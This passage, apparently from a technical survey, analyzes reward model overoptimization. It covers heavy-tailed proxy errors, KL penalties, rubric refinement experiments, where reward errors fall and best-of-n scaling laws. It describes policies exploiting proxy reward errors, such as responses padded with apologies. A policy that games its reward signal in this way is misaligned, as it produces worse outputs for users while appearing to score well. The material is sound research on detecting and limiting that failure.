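*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the corresponding theorems for gold rewards with no upper bound. Both theorems concern score bands of the reference policy, since they give the average gold reward of all its responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of gold reward. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, the average gold reward above the threshold grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, it returns to the reference policy's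 overall average, an outcome called catastrophic Goodhart. The heavy-tailed result needs a slightly stronger condition than the definition above, but the usual heavy-tailed distributions meet it.

A real experiment may stop far short of this limit. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with bounded gold rewards and Student's t noise, at six levels of correlation between proxy and gold reward. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward fell at all six levels, though a higher correlation made the fall smaller and moved it to larger n. With 30 degrees of freedom, gold reward never fell in these simulations, although this noise is also heavy-tailed and must eventually bring gold reward back to its starting level.

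### Heavy tails under a KL budget

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty may not help when a policy is trained on a proxy with heavy-tailed errors. The policy can raise its average proxy reward by writing responses with enormous scores slightly more often, which adds very little KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a proxy reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, so that it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that exceeds 1,000 once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves the same, gains about 1.5 in average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Almost all of its responses are the same as before, so average gold reward barely changes if gold reward is light-tailed.

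If rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, making a tenth of responses score above 10 would raise the average by about 1 and require a KL divergence of about 5 nats, ten times as much as shifting the whole distribution upward by 1.

This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of gold reward, but it proves only that such policies exist, not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing during training, which might let gold reward grow too. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward is unbounded, then gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

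Best-of-n can't exploit rare jackpots as easily as the policy in the example above, because it makes any given response at most n times more likely. That policy makes its jackpots a million times more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the highest of n rewards grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ if the tail of the reward distribution shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to a scale factor. For $\theta = 1/2$, which is heavy-tailed, this limit is $(\log n)^2$. The result doesn't cover power laws such as $x^{-3}$, for which the maximum grows as a power of n. Because the bound applies to the reward that selection maximizes, it limits how large a proxy–gold gap can become but doesn't guarantee that gold reward rises.

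### When the size of the error depends on quality

The reassuring results for light tails all assume that error is independent of gold reward. They can fail even when error averages zero at every level of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which gold reward is normal with variance 1. The proxy has no error for responses with a gold reward above 1 or below −1, and for the rest it adds normal noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2.

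A response can get a proxy score above 6 through high quality or a large error. To do so on quality alone, it needs a gold reward above 6, which happens about once in a billion responses. A mediocre response needs an error of roughly three standard deviations, and about one response in a thousand is mediocre with an error that large. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say that expected gold reward tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better mediocre responses need slightly smaller errors. With either limit, gold reward stops improving even though the noise is light-tailed.

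Gold reward can also end up below its starting level. Gui and colleagues prove that if gold reward is bounded and normal noise has its largest spread at one particular level of gold reward, the expected gold reward of the top scorers converges to that level. If the spread is largest for the worst responses, very strict selection returns the worst responses. This happens because the logarithm of the chance of a large normal error depends on the square of its size divided by the variance, so at extreme scores a wider spread outweighs any fixed advantage from higher quality. When they simulated noise that was widest for poor responses, gold reward fell in four of six settings by n = 512. The largest drop was 1.94 from the peak, to below the level of a random pick. In one of the four settings, the proxy ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

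Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same effect for tasks with correct and incorrect answers. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean, going from one sample to two improves accuracy. If incorrect answers have the wider spread, accuracy eventually falls to zero. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at around

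$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

This crossover is approximate, is not the exact n with the best accuracy, and is very sensitive to the spreads. If correct answers lead by 1 point on average and have a standard deviation of 1, incorrect answers catch up at about n = 7 when their standard deviation is 1.5, but at about n = 3,000 when it is 1.25. An experiment that stopped at n = 1,000 might show overoptimization in the first case and none in the second, although the same mechanism applies in both.

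### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for the generated text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and an outlier that could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution. The results for generated text matter more here because no developer would use random tokens as a reference policy.

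Sampling gives little information about responses rarer than about one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was extremely improbable under Llama and scored only about 2.6 points above Starling's average. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only 0.026. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a stronger search might find higher scores.

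These measurements are of the proxy's scores, but the theorems are about its errors. If error is independent of gold reward, light-tailed scores rule out a heavy upper tail in the errors. At least about half of all responses have a gold reward no lower than the median, so such a tail would appear in the scores with at least about half its weight. Without independence, the scores can be light-tailed even when the errors are heavy-tailed, if extreme errors and extreme gold rewards cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. It could happen if a proxy gave unremarkable scores to a few disastrous responses. Its errors on those responses would be huge, but they would not be among the responses it scored highest.

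*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of a proxy's scores for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But it scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many responses crowd near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term for distributions with rare, enormous values, which are impossible when scores are capped at 1. A heavy tail in *Best-of-Tails* is therefore not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

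Gui and colleagues tested newer reward models, including one from the 2025 Skywork series, but they measured the average correctness of the top-scoring responses, not the shape of the error tail. They also found that the spread of the highest scores predicted where a limit on n would improve results no better than chance. That fits their point about ranks, since taking logarithms of positive scores can make a heavy tail light without changing any best-of-n pick.

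For tasks with checkable answers, they recommend plotting, for incorrect responses only, the logarithm of the fraction that score above each level. A line that bends downward suggests normal-like noise, a straight line suggests an exponential tail, and a line that flattens suggests a heavy tail. Experiments with a gold model allow a more direct check, because each response's error is the gap between its proxy and gold scores.

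Light-tailed errors that are independent of gold reward should not cause overoptimization in the limit, so if open reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on gold reward, because policies optimized toward high error may activate features in the proxy that also make responses worse. They also leave open that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

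## Which reward errors optimization finds

Reward errors that depend on gold reward can do very different amounts of harm. Optimization still ends at a good response if the proxy ranks a good response above an excellent one, but it ends at a bad response if the proxy scores a bad one as excellent. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of the second error, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, the policy kept producing them, and training collapsed.

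It isn't clear how common such overrated responses are. Yano and colleagues used six open reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. This wider spread could put some incorrect responses above nearly all the correct ones, but it could also come from very low scores, so the variance alone doesn't show that the highest-scoring responses are incorrect.

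The effect of a reward error also depends on how often the reference policy produces the misjudged response. If it produces that response half the time, the error can affect best-of-2, but if it does so once in 10,000 samples, the error has almost no effect until n reaches the thousands.

### The case for errors at the top

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in what they call the high-reward region. Their model makes four assumptions:

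- For each prompt, the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses are uniform between 0 and 1. Gold reward is then the same as quality rank, and a policy's average gold reward is its win rate against the reference policy.
- Proxy reward is a fixed function $f$ of gold reward, so two responses of equal quality always get the same proxy score.
- Proxy rewards are also uniform between 0 and 1. The proxy can therefore put responses in the wrong order, but it can't stretch or compress the scale.
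- Training reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, in which a response with proxy reward $u$ becomes more likely in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$.

Their Theorem 1 follows by averaging gold reward over this policy. A response with proxy reward $u$ has gold reward $f^{-1}(u)$. If $w(u)$ is the weight that the trained policy gives to proxy reward $u$, average gold reward is

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}.$$

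The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Every allowed proxy has the same score distribution, so KL divergence depends only on $\beta$. This makes it easy to compare proxies at equal optimization strength.

The exponential factor gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses. At $\beta = 0.05$ (about 2 nats), a response with a proxy reward of 1 gets 7 times the weight of one at 0.9 and about 22,000 times the weight of one at 0.5. At this $\beta$, mistakes in the lower half of the ranking hardly matter.

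Zhang and colleagues compare two faulty proxies. Their "top c% wrong" proxy reverses the order of the best c% of responses and ranks the rest correctly, while their "worst c% wrong" proxy does the same with the worst c%. They report that the win rate collapses at high KL divergence when the proxy misranks the best responses, but quickly approaches the optimum when it ranks even just the best 10% correctly. They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy in high-reward regions, and that ranking high-quality responses accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning.

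### Misordered good responses do little damage

The theorem also lets us directly compare misordering good responses with overrating bad ones. The table gives average gold reward for a correct proxy and three faulty ones. The proxy in the last column, which is not one of the paper's examples, ranks the worst tenth of responses at the top and keeps the rest in the right order. It also satisfies all four assumptions.

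| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Best 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed | Worst 10% ranked on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Reversing the order of the best tenth produces slight overoptimization. Gold reward peaks at about 0.925 near 2.3 nats, then declines towards 0.90. No reordering within the best tenth could make it end below 0.90, because the response the proxy scores highest would still be better than 90% of what the reference policy writes.

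The "top c% wrong" proxy ends at a win rate of 1 − c, so it would fall to the starting level of 0.50 only if it reversed the whole better half of the responses. If a real gold-reward curve returns to its starting level, the proxy must be giving its highest scores to responses that are mediocre or worse, not just misordering a few excellent ones.

Ranking the worst tenth at the top has a far larger effect. Gold reward rises slightly to 0.55, drops below its starting level at about 0.7 nats, and ends at 0.10. The earlier best-of-n example, in which the top 1% is worthless, has this type of error.

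The table also shows that accuracy among the best responses is not always enough. A proxy that ranks the best tenth correctly and reverses the rest does worse than one that reverses the best tenth and ranks the rest correctly, until about 2.4 nats, roughly the KL divergence of best-of-30. At 1 nat, the first proxy has gained almost nothing. A proxy that ranks the best 40% correctly reaches 0.85 at 1 nat, close to the 0.86 of a perfect proxy. This agrees with the paper's finding that ranking about the best 40% correctly is nearly optimal.

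Part of the disagreement comes from the term "high-reward." Zhang and colleagues use it for high gold reward, but the exponential in their theorem is a function of $u$, the proxy reward. The distinction makes no difference when a proxy misorders only the best responses, because the same responses have high gold reward and high proxy reward. But when a proxy ranks terrible responses on top, the most damaging errors are on responses with the lowest gold reward. The theorem supports the claim that errors at high proxy reward dominate under strong optimization, but it doesn't show that developers should mainly worry about telling excellent responses from great ones.

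Two of the assumptions could change these numbers. One is treating gold reward as a rank, which hides how much better an excellent response is than a good one. If gold reward were normally distributed, a proxy that reversed the order of the best tenth of responses would hold the policy at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, while a correct proxy would let it keep improving without limit. The loss could be large, although the policy would still end far above its starting level.

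The assumption that proxy reward depends only on gold reward is more restrictive. It rules out a proxy that overrates bad responses containing an apology but correctly scores equally bad responses without one. Real reward models can respond to length, wording or format, which vary among responses of the same quality.

### Experiments with refined rubrics

Zhang and colleagues also tested their idea by training language models with proxy rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked each response against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the response met.

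The researchers gave GPT-4.1 two responses to the same prompt and asked it to revise the scoring rubric to distinguish between them. In one medical example, both responses correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes and scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria, including one about urgent imaging, and the responses then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The experiment varied the responses used for these revisions. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some rubrics went through several rounds, each using the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. For the most diverse version, the researchers drew 16 responses per prompt from a wider set of strong models.

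They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's responses against those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. Since GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, it had the same role as the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. General and health training each used 5,000 prompts, and finance used 1,147. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

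| Rubric used for training | General (filtered prompts) | General (LMArena prompts) | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

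Win rates rise at every step in all four columns. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one, which makes it less likely that the gains only reflect GPT-4.1's biases. However, refining the rubric with one good pair raised the health win rate slightly but lowered the HealthBench score to 0.291.

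In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the initial rubric or a rubric revised with a single pair peaked early, then declined rapidly in win rate and benchmark score. The most refined rubrics greatly delayed this overoptimization but did not prevent it.

To find out why, the researchers measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. They used pairs written by Qwen3-8B for the high-reward region and pairs written by the weaker base model for the low-reward region. Ties counted as errors, so a rubric could score below 50% without doing worse than guessing.

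| Rubric | Agreement on stronger responses | Agreement on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair most clearly supports the paper's argument. The great pair improved agreement on stronger responses by 3.6 points and reduced it on weaker ones by 1.2, yet the trained models won more often in every domain. The last step, adding diversity, counts against it, because win rates rose again even though agreement fell on the stronger responses and rose on the weaker ones. Each figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

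These experiments show that rubrics revised with better responses train better models, but not which errors caused the decline in the longer runs. The researchers chose the "high-reward" pairs according to which model wrote them, not by rubric score, and did not check whether the rubrics gave top scores to bad responses. A new criterion can separate two excellent answers and also catch a bad answer that previously received full marks. The revised medical rubric, for instance, also gained a criterion for avoiding an incorrect primary diagnosis. Either effect could delay overoptimization.

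Another experiment in the paper suggests that a proxy needs to judge the policy's own responses accurately, not just excellent responses. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on health responses, again with preferences from GPT-4.1. A reward model trained on pairs of responses from the base model led to a win rate of 26.8%. One trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to 22.4%, even though its training data came entirely from the high-quality region. Combining the two datasets gave a win rate of 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was the same as with the base model's pairs alone.

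### Rare errors and common errors

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines how much optimization it takes to reach an error, a question the theorem in *Chasing the Tail* mostly leaves open. Wahi uses a model small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible responses and two proxies that make different mistakes.

| Response | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
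|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is accurate on the three common responses but overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B makes only small errors except on response a, which is worthless and makes up half of the reference policy's output. These values give the following gold rewards under best-of-n.

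| n | Gold reward with proxy A | Gold reward with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, selection first finds response c, which is good. Gold reward falls only when n is large enough for d and e to appear regularly. With proxy B, the second draw already lowers gold reward, because response a appears in at least one of two draws 75% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes both patterns among four possible shapes for a gold-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

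Wahi found the same contrast for the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. With proxy A, gold reward rose to 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. With proxy B, it fell from the start. A third method, a simplified stand-in for prompt optimization, could only shift probability in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Under this method, gold reward ended at 0.60 with proxy A but at 0.04 with proxy B, so restricting the optimizer gave good protection against proxy A's rare error but almost no protection against proxy B's common one.

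The numbers in this model are invented, so they can't show which pattern is typical of real reward models, but they help to interpret measured curves. Gold reward initially rose in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so overrated common responses can't have dominated there. But on a coding benchmark, Gui and colleagues found three real reward models for which correctness fell as soon as a second response was drawn.

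A common error should also be easier to catch before optimization begins. A random sample of 100 responses from the five-response model would contain about 50 copies of response a but would have only a 39% chance of including response e.

The proxy–gold gap can understate an error that is common in the reference policy's outputs. Proxy B overrates those outputs by 0.44 on average, and setting both rewards to zero at the reference policy subtracts this 0.44 from the gap. After this adjustment, the gap at the end of best-of-n is 0.46 with proxy B and 0.91 with proxy A, even though gold reward ends lower with proxy B.

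How quickly optimization finds a rare error can also depend on the size of the overrating. In best-of-n, an even chance of selecting response e would still take about 138 draws if its proxy score were raised from 1 to 2. Under the KL-penalized objective, a higher score reduces the optimization needed. Response e starts out 32 times less likely than c and leads it by 0.2 points, so the two become equally likely when $1/\beta = \ln(32)/0.2$, or about 17. With a score of 2, this would happen at about 3.

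### When an error helps training

The comparisons so far assume that a policy reaches the optimum for its proxy. In practice, the policy changes gradually during training, and some responses can slow its progress. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this process for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. They show that training on an incorrect reward can increase gold reward faster than training on the correct one.

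In the simplest version of their model, each response $y$ has its own adjustable parameter, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that response more likely relative to the others. Training changes the logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its proxy reward, and $V$ the policy's current average proxy reward. A response gains when it scores above average, but a rare response gains slowly however good it is.

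Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A mediocre response has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The remaining 79% is spread thinly over many bad responses with a gold reward of −1. Shang and colleagues use these rewards in their simulations, but the probabilities here are only for illustration.

If the proxy equals gold reward, the average reward is −0.62. The logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. That of the mediocre response grows at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The mediocre response gains probability so quickly that the best response initially loses it. Once nearly all outputs are mediocre, the average reward is close to 0.8. Progress then almost stops because the best response is only 0.2 above average and even rarer than before.

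If the proxy instead wrongly scores the mediocre response as −1, an error of 1.8 points, the average proxy reward becomes −0.98 and only the best response is above average. The best response's logit grows at 0.020 while the mediocre response's logit slowly shrinks, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

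The benefit depends on treating the responses as unrelated. In a real language model, making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar ones. The analysis shows that when the mediocre and best responses share features, moving towards the mediocre one doesn't necessarily delay progress towards the best one. When their features conflict, the delay can be even longer, and the policy may never reach the best response.

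In the same analysis, some errors make little difference. If a bad response gets the wrong proxy reward but still scores below the policy's initial average, it generally won't gain probability. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect for a limited time, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. It is therefore consistent with the five-response model, in which rare errors eventually ruin the result. In the simplest version of the model, the proof keeps the policy within 1% of the correct one up to time 2 only if the misjudged responses have a total starting probability below about 2 in 100 billion. By then, the mediocre response's logit in the example above has risen by only about 0.7, so the theorem gives no assurance about rare errors in a long training run.

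Harmful errors include the familiar case of a bad response that gets a higher proxy reward than the best response. But a common bad response can also do harm with only a middling proxy reward, because the policy may get stuck on it, just as it did on the mediocre response. This error might not show up as overoptimization, because gold and proxy reward could both level off early.

Shang and colleagues observed a similar effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the initial model, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could lead it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally difficult, either reward scheme tended to work.

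They also tried using these categories to predict which reward models would train the best policies. Standard accuracy penalizes a reward model whenever it scores a rejected response above the preferred one. Their revised measure ignores the mistake if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. The theory evidently leaves out much of what makes a reward model work well.

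An error that helps policy gradient can be very damaging in best-of-n, which involves no training that could get stuck. In the example with a 1% chance of the best response, best-of-10 with the correct proxy returns a bad response only 9% of the time, because the ten draws usually include a mediocre one. If the proxy gives the mediocre response a score of −1, the same as the bad ones, best-of-10 returns a bad response 72% of the time.

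## Best-of-n experiments: gold reward as n grows

Best-of-n isolates the effect of selection, because the policy stays fixed and only n changes. Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward, measured from its starting level, follows a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results for each proxy. At small $d$, the $\alpha$ term dominates and gold reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$. The $\beta$ term grows with $d^2$ and eventually outweighs the $\alpha$ term. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where gold reward peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Gold reward returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the $d$ of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

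KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so this decline takes very many samples. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical proxy whose gold reward peaks at n = 100.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 5.2 million | 14.5 | 0% |

Under this law, a developer who misses the best n by a factor of ten loses less than 15% of the possible gain.

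Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the results accurately. The test is less demanding than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because $d$ only rises from 2.4 to 3.2. But they chose the formula before seeing the new results, and its accuracy makes a sudden collapse in average gold reward just beyond n = 1,000 unlikely.

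"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports finding no satisfactory formula for proxy reward. Proxy reward is almost linear in $d$, but it curves slightly, so a straight line fits poorly. Fitting the quadratic form to proxy reward gave much smaller values of $\beta$ than fitting it to gold reward, and the extrapolations to higher KL divergence were too low. The law therefore predicts gold reward but not the proxy–gold gap, which also depends on proxy reward.

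### Proxy size and training data

Larger proxies have smaller values of $\beta$, so gold reward falls more slowly. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change smoothly with proxy size, approximately in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues used these trends to predict the peak gold reward for proxies of different sizes. The peak occurs at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, which one of their captions incorrectly gives as the maximum gold reward. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely more accurate than chance and didn't follow the trend.

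More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The extra passes didn't improve gold reward either, so the proxies were limited by too little data rather than too few training steps. Larger proxies didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to get past this threshold, although, according to the paper, other internal findings contradict this result.

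Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. Validation loss is an average over ordinary pairs of responses, so two proxies with the same loss could still differ greatly in how they score the top 0.1% of responses.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compares policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which in best-of-n means nearly the same n. This suggests that the proxy's errors depend more on a response's rank among the policy's own outputs than on its absolute quality. If the proxy stopped working above a fixed level of quality, the larger policy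 should have reached that level with fewer samples. However, two policy sizes are not much evidence.

### What α and β measure

Proxy reward is roughly linear in $d$, so Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart effects. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart effects, and interpret its decline in larger proxy models as a smooth improvement in robustness.

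The earlier normal-noise example shows why regressional Goodhart should affect $\alpha$. When gold reward and noise had equal variance, the gold reward of best-of-n was 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29 at n = 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing by $d$ gives 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, so the curve is almost a straight line with $\alpha \approx 0.93$ and $\beta \approx 0$. A perfect proxy would give a slope of about 1.3, so noise lowers $\alpha$ without making gold reward fall.

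The difference between the two slopes is a less reliable measure of noise because it depends on the proxy's scale. In this example, halving the proxy reward lowers its slope from about 1.87 to 0.93, which removes the difference but none of the noise. Gao and colleagues rescale their proxies to match soft labels, so their slope differences probably understate regressional Goodhart. Comparing $\alpha$ with the slope for a perfect proxy would avoid this problem.

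Even then, we could not tell from $\alpha$ what caused the shortfall. The paper also discusses causal Goodhart, in which a feature correlates with quality without contributing to it. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, so a proxy that learns to reward length will favor longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. The researchers expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves.

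$\beta$ is also hard to interpret because the curve can bend even when the proxy hasn't failed. Suppose gold reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the proxy is perfect. Best-of-n then gains 0.41 at n = 10, 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.50 at n = 1,000. The gain per unit of $d$ drops from 0.35 to 0.21 because gold reward is approaching its maximum, and some of this drop would show up in $\beta$ in a quadratic fit. Real gold rewards may show a milder version of this effect. Aouad and colleagues found that gold scores for all four prompts they examined were skewed towards low scores, so the best responses were closer together than a normal distribution would predict. A positive $\beta$ therefore doesn't establish extremal Goodhart. The fall in gold reward is better evidence, since neither a ceiling nor normal noise can cause it.

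### The score bands behind a falling curve

The earlier derivation shows that if gold reward falls as n grows past the peak, it must also fall as proxy rank rises somewhere near the top of the reference policy's responses. Gao and colleagues don't plot the gap in each score band, but the shape of their law gives some idea of how gold reward changes across bands.

Here $q$ is again the fraction of responses that outscore the pick. The average of $\log(1/q)$ over best-of-n picks is about $\log n + 0.58$, and $d^2$ is about $\log n - 1$. Apart from a constant, the penalty $\beta d^2$ therefore behaves as if gold reward fell gradually across many bands, losing $\beta$ each time $q$ shrank by a factor of $e$, or about $2.3\beta$ each time it shrank by a factor of ten.

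If gold reward dropped sharply at one rank, with the same top fraction of responses worthless for every prompt, increasing n by a factor of 22 would take gold reward from 90% to 10% of what it would otherwise be. The law predicts a more gradual fall. For the hypothetical proxy that peaks at n = 100, gold reward falls from 90% of its peak at n = 1,400 to 10% at n = 2.5 million, a factor of about 1,700. The later part of this range is well beyond what the experiments tested.

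But the curve also averages over prompts, so each prompt could have a sharp drop at a different rank while the average declines gradually.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives a condition for the peak that says something about the selected responses themselves. If $g(u)$ is average gold reward at proxy rank $u$, differentiating the best-of-n average with respect to n gives

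$$\frac{dG}{dn} = \int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The average of $\log u$ over the picks is $-1/n$, so the right-hand side equals the covariance between $g(u)$ and $\log u$ among the picks. While gold reward is rising with n, higher-ranked picks tend to have higher gold reward than lower-ranked ones. At the peak, $g(u)$ and $\log u$ are uncorrelated, and beyond it higher-ranked picks tend to have lower gold reward. An experimenter could therefore use the picks at a single value of n to estimate whether gold reward has passed its peak.

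The same paper claims that gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded gold reward, but this is too strong. In the earlier example of a proxy that adds 10 points for a certain phrase, gold reward rises, falls and rises again, and limiting it to between −5 and 5 would barely change this. The error matters because the paper's method for choosing n relies on finding a point where the derivative is zero, and there may be several.

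In a synthetic experiment, the researchers deliberately placed the proxy's errors among its highest scores. They drew 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and set gold reward equal to the proxy score except in a top band, where gold reward fell as the proxy score rose. As n grew, gold reward followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With errors in only the top 5%, best-of-n was already doing noticeably worse by n = 50, where the best version of a softer selection rule earned about 10% more gold reward. The experiment shows that errors in a narrow top band are enough to produce this curve, but not that trained reward models have such errors.

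The paper also used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and 12,600 responses per prompt. With some of these proxies, gold reward peaked and then declined as n grew. With others, it fell throughout, so the best choice was not to select at all.

### How peak gold reward grows with preference data

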